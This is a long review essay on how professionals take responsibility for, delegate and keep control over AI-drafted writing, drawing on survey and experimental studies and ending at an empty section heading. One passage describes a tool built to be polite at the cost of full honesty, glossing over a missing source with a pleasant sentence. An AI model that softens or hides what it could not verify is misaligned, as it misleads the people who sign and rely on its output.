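The design has an obvious weakness because participants chose how to write after seeing the pay. People who cared little about their essay may have been more likely to use the generated draft, and might have been unwilling to take responsibility for the essay however they wrote it. Li and colleagues adjusted for pay, writing confidence and familiarity with ChatGPT, among other things, but not for how much people cared. The criticism was also imaginary, and no participant risked losing a professional licence. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people's sense of responsibility can weaken, but a poor guide to how much it weakens in a surveyor or a lawyer.

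*The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), a study of research interviewers, includes a professional's own description of their responsibility. Eighteen people with interviewing experience each conducted three short online interviews, the first without AI. In the other two, a tool followed the conversation and suggested what to ask next, either as keywords on request or as complete questions that appeared unprompted. Participants learned only at the end that the interviewee was a research assistant playing a role.

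With the tool, participants asked about nine or ten follow-up questions per interview instead of six, and roughly three of these drew on the AI's suggestions. They rated their sense of control above 6 out of 7 with both versions, and several insisted that they had to make the final decision. One of them, who had ten years' experience in law and policy research, said that an AI-suggested question would be "my responsibility" because he chose to ask it. He also expected to feel "less guilty" if it backfired.

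This was one man out of 18, talking about a simulated interview, so his remarks don't support a claim about interviewers in general. His two remarks are compatible, because the first correctly described his duty and the second predicted how he would feel. In a survey that covered only duty, he would have counted as fully responsible. The prediction matters because people often check things to avoid feeling terrible later. If they expect to feel less terrible because a machine was involved, they may be less willing to spend another two minutes on the council's records. This is a guess about motive, as neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured whether people who felt less responsible also checked less.

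The sense of ownership weakens as well. In postcard studies by Draxler and colleagues, people did not feel that generated text was theirs but often published it without crediting the AI. The researchers called this the "AI ghostwriter effect". Their second study compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more likely to see the human as the text's owner, and the gap between who they felt owned the text and whom they named as author was also larger for the human. They gave similar justifications in both cases. People seem to have applied to AI an old habit of putting their names on text they don't consider their own.

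Feeling no ownership of a text need not make someone careless with it. A politician can feel that way about a speech and still have an assistant check every figure in it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, however, people who received generated drafts reported less ownership and less willingness to answer for some faults. The two feelings may decline together, though the experiment can't establish whether one causes the other.

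### Less credit and no less blame

How other people judge the signer may also affect how the signer behaves. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that a person who uses AI may deserve less credit for good work while remaining just as much to blame for bad work. It starts from the ordinary idea that people can be blamed for carelessness alone, even if they meant no harm and made hardly any effort, but earn credit only by contributing something, such as effort, talent or sacrifice. AI reduces the effort and skill that go into a text, which removes some of the grounds for credit, but publishing the text unread is still just as careless.

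They warn that this could produce "achievement gaps" at work, meaning good results that no employee can claim as an achievement. Someone who used to write reports and now supervises a system that writes them would still be at fault when a report was wrong, but would have fewer chances to excel.

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp and colleagues tested how the public judges people who publish AI-assisted writing. They surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had either written the post by hand from information on the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation.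 Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The table shows how the average rating changed when Robin used AI instead of writing by hand. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
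| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the data from participants whose Robin wrote by hand.

The results mostly fit the argument. Participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit for using a standard model, and in no country did they assign significantly less blame. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI at all, which went beyond what the theory predicted. Chinese participants did not give Robin significantly more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. In Britain and the United States, though, personalisation restored most of the lost credit, perhaps because people counted the effort that had gone into Robin's earlier writing. Similarly, a client might think better of a surveyor whose tool was trained on years of the surveyor's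 own reports, although this training would not make the 2014 date any more likely to be right.

Robin skimmed the post in every version of the story, so we can't tell from the experiment whether careful checking would win back credit, or reduce the blame for an error missed despite it. By the argument's own reasoning, checking should win back credit, because tracking down a source takes effort and often skill. I would expect a surveyor who had spent an hour checking to feel unfairly treated if the client gave all the credit to the software.

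Under these conditions, disclosing AI use helps colleagues and clients but puts the person who discloses it at a disadvantage. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to state how they used AI, and they submitted their own ChatGPT brainstorming document with their article. But if the public reacts as it did to Robin, people who admit to using a standard model lose credit for what is good in the work and are still blamed just as much for what is bad. Earp and colleagues note that this could discourage people from acknowledging AI use.

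### Concealed drafts and unknown checks

Many people do keep quiet about using AI. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic had conducted using an AI interviewer, with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. The study looked at five things that colleagues normally infer from a piece of work: whose voice it is in, who can vouch for it, how uncertain its author was, how much attention they paid and how much effort they put in. A language model did most of the coding.

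For each one, they recorded whether participants tried to keep the inference sound, for instance by rewriting a draft in their own words, or let AI make it unreliable. On voice and on who could stand behind the work, participants protected the inference in 344 cases and let AI make it unreliable in 464. On uncertainty, attention and effort, the figures were 50 and 822. Participants made some effort to keep their work recognisably theirs, but very little to show colleagues how they had done it.

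Of the five themes, standing behind the work is the closest to final responsibility, and the only one that people protected more often than not. Scientists protected it by nine to one. One scientist checked every reference because expert reviewers would be reading the application and, by the scientist's estimate, the AI supplied quotations that did not exist about half the time. This is encouraging, but the coding was least reliable for this theme. Two people who coded a sample of 50 transcripts by hand agreed only weakly with the model about where the theme was present, though they reproduced the broader contrast.

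Professionals who conceal their use of AI also conceal how they checked its output. One technical writer had clients who wanted AI-written articles that detection software would not flag. To catch invented citations, the writer asked the AI for the first sentence of the first body paragraph of each source, and reported that this had always worked so far. Unless the writer then opens the source, this check relies on the same AI that may have invented the citation. A client who receives the list of references cannot tell whether the writer opened the sources or relied on the AI's answers.

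A software developer described sharing AI methods openly with other developers while hiding them from management. After finishing one investigation in 16 minutes, the developer kept quiet and took the rest of the day off. The manager might reasonably assume that the investigation had received a full day's care. Another worker edited AI-generated reports and sometimes added a grammatical error so that colleagues would know a human was involved. Such an error would mislead readers who take small mistakes as a sign of personal attention.

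Signs of uncertainty disappear in a similar way. A medical student used an AI tool to go over a diagnosis and treatment plan before presenting them to a senior doctor. This may well improve the plan, but the senior doctor no longer hears the hesitation that would have shown where to ask more questions.

Colleagues who detect AI use may not say so. The owner of a small handyman business came to believe a graphic designer was just pasting instructions into an AI tool. The owner didn't raise this with her, but began writing the instructions as if for the AI and thought about cutting out the "middleman". The designer therefore had no chance to explain any checking or correcting she may have been doing.

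All of this evidence comes from what people told an AI interviewer in 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody observed them at work. But Van Nuenen and colleagues sensibly conclude that a general rule to disclose AI use will not do much, and that employers should specify which human acts must remain open to inspection, and by whom. A "drafted with AI" note on the survey report would warn a colleague to be careful, but it would not show whether anyone had compared the damp readings with the notebook.

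### What a manager can ask

A manager will therefore learn very little by asking staff whether they are accountable for their AI-assisted work. The newsletter writer would say yes, and so would the interviewer who expected to feel less guilty. The manager will learn more by picking one document and asking what the person who signed it did.

The manager might ask the surveyor which statements in the survey report were checked against something outside the draft, and against what. A surveyor who verified the report can point to the notebook, the photograph or the council's records. One who only proofread it will probably talk about how well it reads. The manager should also ask which statements nobody checked. If the surveyor answers, "The roof history, because I had ten minutes," the manager can find more time or take that paragraph out of the template.

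To gauge how responsible the surveyor feels, the manager can ask what they would tell the buyer if the 2014 date turned out to be wrong. A surveyor who mentions the software first may have handed over some of the responsibility along with the drafting. None of these studies tested such questions, and staff could learn to give good answers, so it is worth opening one or two of the sources they name.

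Staff will answer honestly only if doing so doesn't harm them too much. A manager who praises fast delivery and treats any use of AI as wrongdoing will mostly hear that everything was checked. It would help to allow time for checking when setting deadlines, and to ask the same questions about reports written without AI, so that staff can discuss what they didn't check without first having to admit they used AI.

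## How the stakes of a task change the control people want

Before anyone can check a draft, someone must decide how much of the work to give to the machine. In the surveyor's case, a colleague made that decision months earlier by adding a roof history to the template. There is only partial evidence that people who choose for themselves hand over less when an error would be more serious. They do get more involved in work that matters, but they also bring a lot of it to AI, and their trust in the tool and enjoyment of the task seem to influence their choice too.

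### Five levels of human involvement

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person takes part in a task that an AI system helps with. It is meant to complement scales that start from what the machine can do, such as the one for self-driving cars. A higher level is not better in itself, because different tasks suit different levels.

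| Level | What the person contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Nothing; the AI handles the task alone | Backing up a website's files |
| H2 | A little input, to get the best result | Turning a doctor's dictation into a written record, with a transcriptionist settling the unclear words |
| H3 | An equal share; the two do better together than either would alone | Building a legal argument, with the lawyer and the AI each finding cases and weak points |
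| H4 | Input without which the AI can't complete the task | Inspecting a bank, with the examiner choosing which loans to question and the AI compiling the records |
| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the AI can't function | Planning a magazine issue, with the editor asking the AI for the odd fact or headline |

Each example for H2 to H5 comes from an occupation in which workers mostly chose that level, but the placement of each task is only illustrative.

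Between January and May 2025, the Stanford team collected ratings from 1,500 American workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI system to do it for them and how much they would need to collaborate with the AI. H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5.

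The team also asked 52 AI experts what level of human involvement was technically feasible for each task. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5%, and experts chose a higher level for the remaining quarter or so. Financial examiners, who check that banks follow the rules, mostly chose H4 where the experts chose H1. Lawyers chose H3 where the experts chose H2. By contrast, aerospace engineers chose H3 for work that the experts mostly rated H5.

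These answers are only a rough guide to how much control people want, because workers were asked how much collaboration a task would need. A worker who chose H4 may have wanted control or may just have had a low opinion of AI in early 2025. The experts were also judging the systems of that time. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap between what is feasible and what workers want has probably grown.

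People also disagreed a lot about the same task. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in how much automation people wanted. The figure rose to about 40% for 238 tasks selected partly because their raters agreed. Stakes are largely a property of the task, so across the full set of tasks they can't explain much of the disagreement between people about what to automate.

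### Where workers and developers differ

The people who build AI tools also affect how much control a user has. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 tasks. Both groups answered the Human Agency Scale question, but the paper mainly compares their preferences on twelve traits an AI system might have. Workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant, practical and flexible, while developers leaned towards polite, strict, imaginative and determined ones. The two groups mostly agreed that a system should adapt to its user and be open to challenge.

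The widest gap was over politeness, which the survey defined as being polite even at the cost of full honesty. It averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale across the 16 sectors where it was significant. In the surveyor's office, a polite tool might output that the roof section "could benefit from further detail", when the surveyor needs to read "no source for 2014". The gap was especially wide in engineering, science and production, where a vague answer can spoil data or waste materials.

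To cover more jobs, Ranjit and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks while imitating workers and developers, and the sector figures come from those simulated answers. The politeness gap was almost the same in the human answers, but some smaller gaps differed.

The Human Agency Scale doesn't capture these differences. Two surveyors could both work at H3 but have very different amounts of control if one's tool flags what it couldn't find and the other's hides the gap with a pleasant sentence.

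### Choosing which email to hand over

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) had people choose between tasks, then compared their choices with the reasons they gave.

Researchers asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. They used GPT-5 to write 16 incoming requests, one for every combination of four attributes: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important or a less important sender, and routine or novel. In one, a vice-president asks for an analysis by the next morning of how a regulatory announcement affects a product launch. In another, an administrative coordinator asks for the monthly headcount figure at any convenient time that week.

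Each participant saw 15 pairs of emails, drawn at random from the 120 possible pairs, and picked the one for which they would rather have an AI draft. This produced 750 choices, each with a short written reason. Lai and colleagues turned the choices into a score for each email with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank things from paired contests. The model finds scores such that

chance that people pick email A over email B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

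The researchers measured how closely the 16 scores followed each attribute. The wish for a draft had a correlation of 0.60 with the effort of writing the reply, 0.24 with both an important sender and a routine request, and none with urgency. Only the result for effort was statistically significant. With 16 emails, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect of the sender's importance. Urgency may have mattered in some cases, since people seemed keener on a draft for an urgent email if the request was routine, but this pattern was not significant either.

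Urgency made no overall difference to what participants picked, but it came first when they ranked the four attributes at the end, with an average rank of 2.06 against 2.18 for effort. It appeared in 20% of the reasons they wrote while choosing and in 66% of their explanations afterwards. Lai and colleagues describe this as a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong for two ranks that are 0.12 apart.

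Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and that a deadline is a more respectable reason for using AI than wanting to avoid hard thinking. Both explanations seem plausible, but the experiment didn't test either of them.

This mistake made little practical difference. A rule that weighted the attributes by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly worse than one that weighted all four equally (58.9%). A rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%, but its weights came from the same choices it was predicting, which inflates its accuracy. A firm that wants to know when its staff would use AI drafts should still look at what they do as well as ask them.

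The sender's importance is the closest thing to stakes in the experiment. If anything, participants wanted a draft slightly more when the sender was important, and most when an important sender wanted something hard to write. Only 4.8% of their reasons mentioned keeping AI away from risky or sensitive work. But wanting a draft doesn't mean wanting to give up control, since a participant might want one for the vice-president's request and then spend an hour rewriting it. Participants also never sent these emails, so none of them had to answer for an error.

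### More help and more involvement

Some of the same Stanford researchers have since studied how people use AI in real work. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai over two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model sorted the conversations into categories the researchers had defined. It rated stakes by whether an error could be undone, who would see the result and how much harm a mistake would do.

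People use AI for more than trivial work. About a third of the conversations involved no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 44% were "consequential", such as a client email that needs careful wording, and 12% were "high-stakes", such as a regulatory filing or a contract with legal liability.

Conversations were also longer when more was at stake, averaging 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. The share of conversations in which people mainly used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. The share in which they mainly reworked it rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, but was 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people asked for explanations instead.

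Shao and colleagues worry that this last change could mean weaker oversight where it matters most. That is possible, but legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, and people who want guidance often don't need a document to edit. Asking for an explanation can also be a sensible step before checking, although an explanation from the same system is not verification. The logs don't show which reading is right, because they don't include what people changed or looked up after copying the text. The researchers also did little testing of the categories by hand, refining each one until the model's labels matched their own on ten sample conversations.

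The language model also rated each conversation on the Human Agency Scale. The person led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of conversations, while the AI did all or nearly all of the work (H1 or H2) in 18%. These totals partly reflect the product studied, since a chatbot requires people to type and the study left out Anthropic's agent products, which can do much more alone. The differences between tasks are more informative. The AI did most of the work in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides but only 5% of those about personal medical guidance, as one would expect if stakes mattered. But the share was also low, at 4%, for fixing consumer hardware, where a mistake usually just wastes a few hours. Someone with a broken printer has to press the buttons and describe what happens, whatever the stakes.

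In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) compared stakes with other influences more directly. They asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The tasks were mostly everyday ones from nine areas of life. The average was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Between those extremes, the ranking doesn't follow how much harm an error could do. People wanted about as much automation in physical health (1.95) as in creative work (1.93), and they wanted more in personal finance (2.07).

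Respondents also rated how much each task affected the well-being of people they cared about. After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other influences, these ratings had no clear relation to how much automation people wanted. Trust in the AI had the strongest relation. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with almost half a point more automation.

This is evidence against a simple effect of stakes, but the adjustments may have hidden part of the effect. The main model compared different people's answers about the same task, which removed any difference in stakes between booking a flight and getting a diagnosis. It also held trust constant, so if people trust AI less with a task because an error would be serious, any resulting change in the control they want appears as an effect of trust.

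In their survey of workers, Shao and colleagues asked how much each task involved uncertainty or high-stakes decisions, physical action, expertise, and communication with other people. In the workers' ratings, communication most distinguished H5 tasks. People may therefore keep a difficult conversation for themselves even when a mistake in it would do less damage than one in a spreadsheet.

There is reasonable evidence that people engage more with the AI's output as stakes rise, but only weak evidence that they want the AI to do less. Some people do want it to do less, including writers who cut the AI's role in their important projects. But a person can hand over most of the drafting and still insist on approving the result. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted the AI to act "autonomously" but also wanted to "approve and review major changes".

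### Enjoyment, identity, confidence and checking

High-stakes tasks are often the ones that professionals trained for, take pride in and find hardest to check. A surveyor who insists on diagnosing damp without AI may want to protect the buyer, or may just want to keep the most interesting part of the job.

Enjoyment has a modest effect of its own on how much control people want. Workers in the survey by Shao and colleagues wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and of tasks whose loss might put them out of work (−0.22). Wheeler and colleagues likewise found that respondents wanted less automation if they worried that it would make life less fulfilling. AI may often affect work that people would rather keep, because Ranjit and colleagues found that the tasks it is most likely to affect are somewhat more often the ones that workers associate with happiness and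 freedom.

The effect of professional identity is harder to isolate. Product managers at Microsoft were reluctant to delegate work that felt part of who they were, and workers in arts, design and media wanted automation for only 17% of their tasks. Yet Wheeler and colleagues found no independent effect for tasks that people saw as affecting their own long-term well-being or identity. Their question combined well-being with identity and covered many household tasks, so it could easily have missed the pride an editor takes in a page.

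Confidence in the AI clearly goes with delegating more. It is harder to tell how delegation relates to people's confidence in their own skill. Shao and colleagues asked workers whether they were a novice, average or expert at each task, but used years of experience instead when analysing who wanted automation. Workers with more than ten years' experience wanted slightly more automation than those with one or two years. They may be tired of routine work, or they may expect to recognise a bad draft. If they are relying on that ability, their willingness to automate is a poor guide for new colleagues, who may not have it yet.

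People rarely mention how easily they can check the result, though it ought to matter a great deal to the person who signs. In the email experiment, 1.3% of the reasons mentioned ease of checking. Another 10% mentioned a template or earlier example, and at least one participant expected the familiar format to make checking faster. Ease of checking may still influence people who don't mention it. Correcting errors in people's pay was among the tasks workers most wanted to automate, with an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. A mistake there would matter a lot to the employee, but a payroll clerk can recalculate the sum. Tracing lost luggage averaged 1.5, one of the two lowest scores. Tasks averaged fewer than nine ratings each, so these two scores don't establish a pattern.

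People's wishes are an unreliable guide to what they should hand over to AI. Someone may keep a harmless task because they like it and delegate a dangerous one because they trust the tool. Many workers also have little choice. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that preference studies mostly ask workers what they want AI to do, but once a system is deployed, workers have only the authority it leaves them.

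### Sorting tasks before the AI drafts them

Professionals, or whoever sets up their templates, can sort tasks with four questions:

1. **Who would an error harm?** If it would only cost the drafter or a close colleague a little time, the AI can do the whole task, with an occasional check.
2. **Can they undo it?** An error that harms a client or the public needs a check before release if a correction would come too late.
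3. **Can the signer verify the draft in the time available?** If the signer can't verify a claim, the AI should not supply it.
4. **Is the skill worth keeping?** If people need the skill to judge a draft, they should go on practising it, even where the AI does well.

The first two questions resemble the test of stakes that Shao and colleagues applied to the Claude conversations. The last is a precaution against the gradual loss of skills, which Shao and colleagues name as a risk but did not measure. *From Tool to Agent* cites workshops in which 54 knowledge workers raised the same concern. Nobody has tested the four questions as a set.

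Here is how a surveyor might answer them for three tasks.

| | Email arranging access to the house | Paragraph on the roof's history | Diagnosis of damp in the rear wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would an error harm? | The surveyor and the seller, who might lose an hour | The buyer | The buyer |
| Can they undo it? | Yes, with another email | Not once the sale has gone through | Not once the sale has gone through |
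| Can the surveyor verify it? | Yes, against the diary | Only if the council's record is available in time | The readings, yes; the cause, only by working it out again |
| Is the skill worth keeping? | No | Finding the record is; wording the paragraph isn't | Yes |
| Decision | The AI writes and sends it (H1) | The AI words it from a record the surveyor has opened; without a record, the report says the history is unknown (H4) | The surveyor settles the cause first, and the AI then helps to explain it (H4 or H5) |

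The last two tasks have similar stakes but need different treatment. A surveyor can look up a roof approval, and once they have checked the record, it hardly matters whether they or the AI write the sentence. Writing it without the AI would not guarantee accuracy, since the surveyor could misremember the date. No register lists the cause of damp, so the surveyor's own judgement is the main check on the AI's. A surveyor who reads a fluent diagnosis first may not look for another cause, so it is safer to write down a conclusion before asking the AI what else could explain the readings.

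The answers will change with circumstances. If the council puts its records online, the roof paragraph becomes much easier to delegate. A trainee should probably draft more by hand than a surveyor with twenty years' experience, because the trainee is still learning to spot a wrong diagnosis. Delegating a passage saves no time if checking the draft would take longer than writing it.

The colleague who maintains the template should answer the questions before the surveyor does. The tool could then leave out the roof's history unless someone had attached a record, so the surveyor would not have to spot an unsupported date with ten minutes left.

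## Which parts of the writing people keep for themselves

Two surveyors who each hand half the work on a report to an AI tool would be at the same level of the Human Agency Scale, even if they keep very different halves. One might decide what is wrong with the house and let the tool write it up, while the other accepts the tool's account of the house and rewrites the sentences until they sound right. The second surveyor may well work harder and still know less about whether the report is true.

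A person can take control of a draft at seven points: the brief, the research, the main idea, the outline, the wording, the choice among versions and the last edit. Researchers have mostly measured how AI help at these points affects people's sense of ownership, a term they use loosely. Polimetla, Gero and Glassman (2025) point out that some studies confuse ownership with control and others collect participants' views without a common framework, so the results are hard to compare. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) often used "ownership" to mean that the text contained their own ideas or that they had written it themselves. These studies rarely check whether the finished text is accurate.

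### The brief

The brief is whatever the tool receives before it writes, such as instructions, notes and a template. The 2014 sentence started in the template. Even if the template ruled out undocumented dates, the surveyor would still have some checking to do, because the tool may not always follow it.

Writing a fuller brief also seems to make people feel that the result is theirs. Joshi (2025) tested two ways of getting people to write longer prompts when asking an AI for a story. One made them hold down the send button, and the other made them keep moving a slider up and down to send a short prompt. Both led to longer prompts and a stronger sense of ownership. When a second experiment added AI suggestions for expanding the prompt, prompts grew longer again, but the sense of ownership did not increase. People may only feel they own words they thought of themselves, or the effect may have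 levelled off. With either method, the AI's text could still contain factual errors.

### The research

*Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me* (Nishal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 science journalists which parts of their work they would let an AI do. All were current or former freelancers. Freelancers sell stories by sending editors a pitch, a short unpaid proposal that describes the idea and how they would report it. In interviews of 60 to 80 minutes, the journalists tried clickable mock-ups of four hypothetical tools and then ranked them.

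| Tool | What it would do | Who starts it | How the journalist steers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch Assist | Research, ideas, drafts and feedback in an open chat | The journalist | Types any request and edits freely |
| Pitch Refine | Research, ideas and drafts, in steps such as improving an opening or finding interviewees | The journalist | Uses set options, such as sliders for tone and length |
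| Pitch Critic | Comments on the journalist's own text for accuracy, clarity and bias | The tool, during writing | Picks the kinds of comment and accepts or rejects each one |
| Pitch Suggest | Finds outlets that want pitches on the journalist's interests, then writes a whole pitch | The tool | Makes a few choices beforehand and small revisions afterwards |

Ten of the 20 participants ranked Pitch Critic first. Another five chose Pitch Suggest because they valued its searching rather than its drafts. The other five preferred Pitch Refine or Pitch Assist.

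Most of the journalists were glad to let a tool search for outlets, datasets and earlier coverage of the same story, as long as they decided what to use. Some also wanted it to name experts to interview, while others wanted only the types of people to approach, because the tool might put white men first if it gave names. A few enjoyed the searching and would rather have kept doing it themselves.

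The journalists welcomed feedback on similar terms. Pitch Critic's suggestions were typically four or five words long, came with an explanation and changed nothing until the journalist agreed. The journalists already checked their own pitches, so they expected the comments to help them decide where to look. But one asked whether they would just be replacing their own bias with the AI's, and another noticed that the mock-up had flagged one phrase and missed sensational language elsewhere.

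Searching and selecting are easy to separate in a pitch, and they should be separated in a survey report too. The tool can find the council's page on roof approvals. If the surveyor opens the record and decides that it belongs in the report, they have also verified the date.

### The main idea

Nearly all the journalists refused to let AI write substantial parts of a pitch, and most wanted the core idea to be their own. They were more relaxed about using AI for headlines and email subject lines, which don't change a story's direction. They differed on what counted as the core idea. One objected to a tool choosing which research papers to cover, and another objected to it suggesting the opening.

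Several of the journalists' reasons for doing this writing themselves had to do with thinking. One said that they worked a story out while writing the first draft and would understand it less if a machine wrote it. The journalist also feared getting stuck on the first angle a machine offered, because it would seem like the correct answer in a way that ideas on a whiteboard do not. Others wanted to protect their voice, skill or pride in the idea. Some also thought it dishonest to have a machine write a pitch, since editors use pitches to judge whether the writer could carry out the story.

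They would make exceptions when they were tired, afraid of rejection or writing a routine story from a press release. Early-career freelancers were especially drawn to faster drafting. Nishal and colleagues treat these exceptions as compromises under pressure. That seems right, though for an employer these conditions may be normal.

The study looked at story pitches by freelance journalists, whose distinctive voice helps them get work. They were reacting to mock-ups, so nobody knows whether they would have kept to these limits with a working tool and a deadline. Voice may matter less to surveyors, whose clients pay for a correct diagnosis and probably don't care about the prose. But the worry about getting stuck on the machine's first idea applies to a diagnosis as much as to a story angle.

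For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers under 35 who used ChatGPT about planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing. Their explanation for which parts people keep is that writers want control of whatever they see as their main contribution. Those who wrote mainly to convey content, such as academics, kept control of the planning and were fairly happy for AI to help with the language, while those who cared most about form, such as novelists, kept control of the wording and revision.

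When writing fiction, one professional novelist in the study would give up almost anything before the sentences, and thought many of the ideas were already circulating. For research papers, which have rigid conventions, the same writer would delegate most of the write-up. What people keep for themselves therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the writer's temperament, and a survey report is much more like a research paper than a novel.

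These writers also gave the AI less to do when a project mattered. One would let it write nearly all of a minor email, but on a very important project would use it only as an editor whose suggestions they could reject. Writers gave the AI more to do when they were short of time or lacked confidence in some part of their writing. The 15 interviews can't show how much a writer would hand over when these reasons conflict, as they would for an urgent, important report in an unfamiliar field.

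### The outline

Many people who want to control the content decide what the text will contain in an outline, which the AI then turns into sentences. Programmers do something similar when they approve an agent's plan before it writes any code. Dividing the work this way is sensible if the draft stays within the outline.

In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays. Some worked without AI, while others had AI help with planning, a complete AI draft based on their own outline, or AI help with revision. All three kinds of help lowered people's sense of ownership, planning help only slightly and the AI draft the most.

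According to an online summary of *From Planning to Revision*, the drop for the AI draft was 1.65 points on the rating scale. People in that group credited the AI with 57% of the text and 27% of the ideas, although the outline was their own. Those who had help with planning or revision credited it with 11% to 16% of the ideas. These are people's own estimates and they are rough, since even the group without AI credited it with 2% to 4%. But the draft clearly added ideas that people did not see as their own.

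A good idea added to an outline usually improves an essay, but in a survey report it may be a claim that nobody can support. Suppose the surveyor's outline reads "rear wall damp near floor, gutter above cracked". The draft might add that the gutter caused the damp, that the plaster needs replacing and that the problem is recent. The surveyor could mark everything that was not in the outline and check those additions first. No one in the experiment tried this, but it should take less time than treating every sentence as equally doubtful. It would miss the surveyor's own errors in the outline.

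Essays written with an AI draft scored 7.27 out of 9 on average, against 5.69 without AI, while AI help with planning or revision made little difference. The scores were based on a rubric for English-language exams, which rewards clear and well-organised argument. A made-up detail, such as a roof approval, would not have lowered the score unless the marker happened to look it up.

### The wording

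The case for letting AI do the wording is strong. The essay scores support it, and so does an experiment with 453 professionals by Noy and Zhang (2023), in which a chat assistant cut the time a writing task took by 40% and raised its graded quality by 18%. *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online lesson that argues for the opposite, cites both results and accepts them.

The lesson's main evidence is a study by Elena Hayoung Lee and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in March 2026. They gave 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management short writing tasks like those in their own jobs. One group wrote by hand, one copied and pasted AI output, and one wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. Everybody then did another task without AI.

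Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that, compared with writing by hand, copying and pasting lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20%, and their confidence in their ability and their sense of meaning by nearly 10%. The group that collaborated with the AI did not differ meaningfully from the group that wrote by hand. People who copied and pasted were more satisfied with their first piece of work, but after the unaided task their satisfaction was 21% lower than that of people who had written by hand both times.

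The experiment shows that drafting first gives people a stronger sense of ownership than pasting AI output. It can't show whether drafting first is better than carefully editing an AI draft, because no group did that. In the essay experiment by Gero and colleagues, people did edit the AI's draft and still felt it was much less their own. Together, the two experiments are fair evidence for writing first, but their results differ on how well it works. The essay writers lost some sense of ownership when AI helped them revise, while the professionals apparently lost none. The professionals may have been readier to see the result as theirs because they were doing tasks from their own occupations.

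Users of a tool for replying to people who seek mental health support online described the same preference. In *PeerPen* (2026), one participant felt most like an author when writing a response first and then having the AI strengthen it. Two others felt that they had only cleaned up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred to write first. *PeerPen* takes this as a sign that who writes first matters more than how much each writes. Three people are weak evidence for that, and the two are hard to separate because someone who writes first usually ends up with more of their own words in the text.

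In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), most students began writing alone, and most of those with access to AI used it in the last fifth of the process. Essays took longer with AI access, averaging 22.5 minutes without it, 27.8 with limited access and 30.4 with unlimited access. Academic writers vary more in how much they write before using AI. Among those in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) who used AI for drafting, 49% gave it a rough paragraph and picked from its improvements, while 34% had it turn bullet points into paragraphs.

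Surveyors have most reason to write their own first draft of the passages that depend on judgement, such as an explanation of what is causing damp. The description of a property's windows can start as a machine draft without much loss.

### Choosing among versions

Some tools offer several versions and let the person pick. In a 2023 study of news headlines, Ding and colleagues found that guiding a model and selecting from its output brought the most benefit for the least time and effort, and that AI help did not reduce people's sense of control.

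A headline is short enough to judge at a glance, and the person choosing it usually knows the story. Choosing among three versions of a fourteen-page report is much harder, and all three may contain the same mistake. Different dates for the roof would at least alert the surveyor to an error, but if all three versions say 2014, picking the best-written one doesn't make the report more accurate.

Selection can also change what people want. Nishal and colleagues imagine an editor whose tool favours headlines that attract clicks. The editor chooses freely each time, but over months could come to favour attention over accuracy. One of their journalists had a safer use for such lists. If all the suggested headlines were bad, they would show the journalist what to avoid when writing a better one.

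### The last edit

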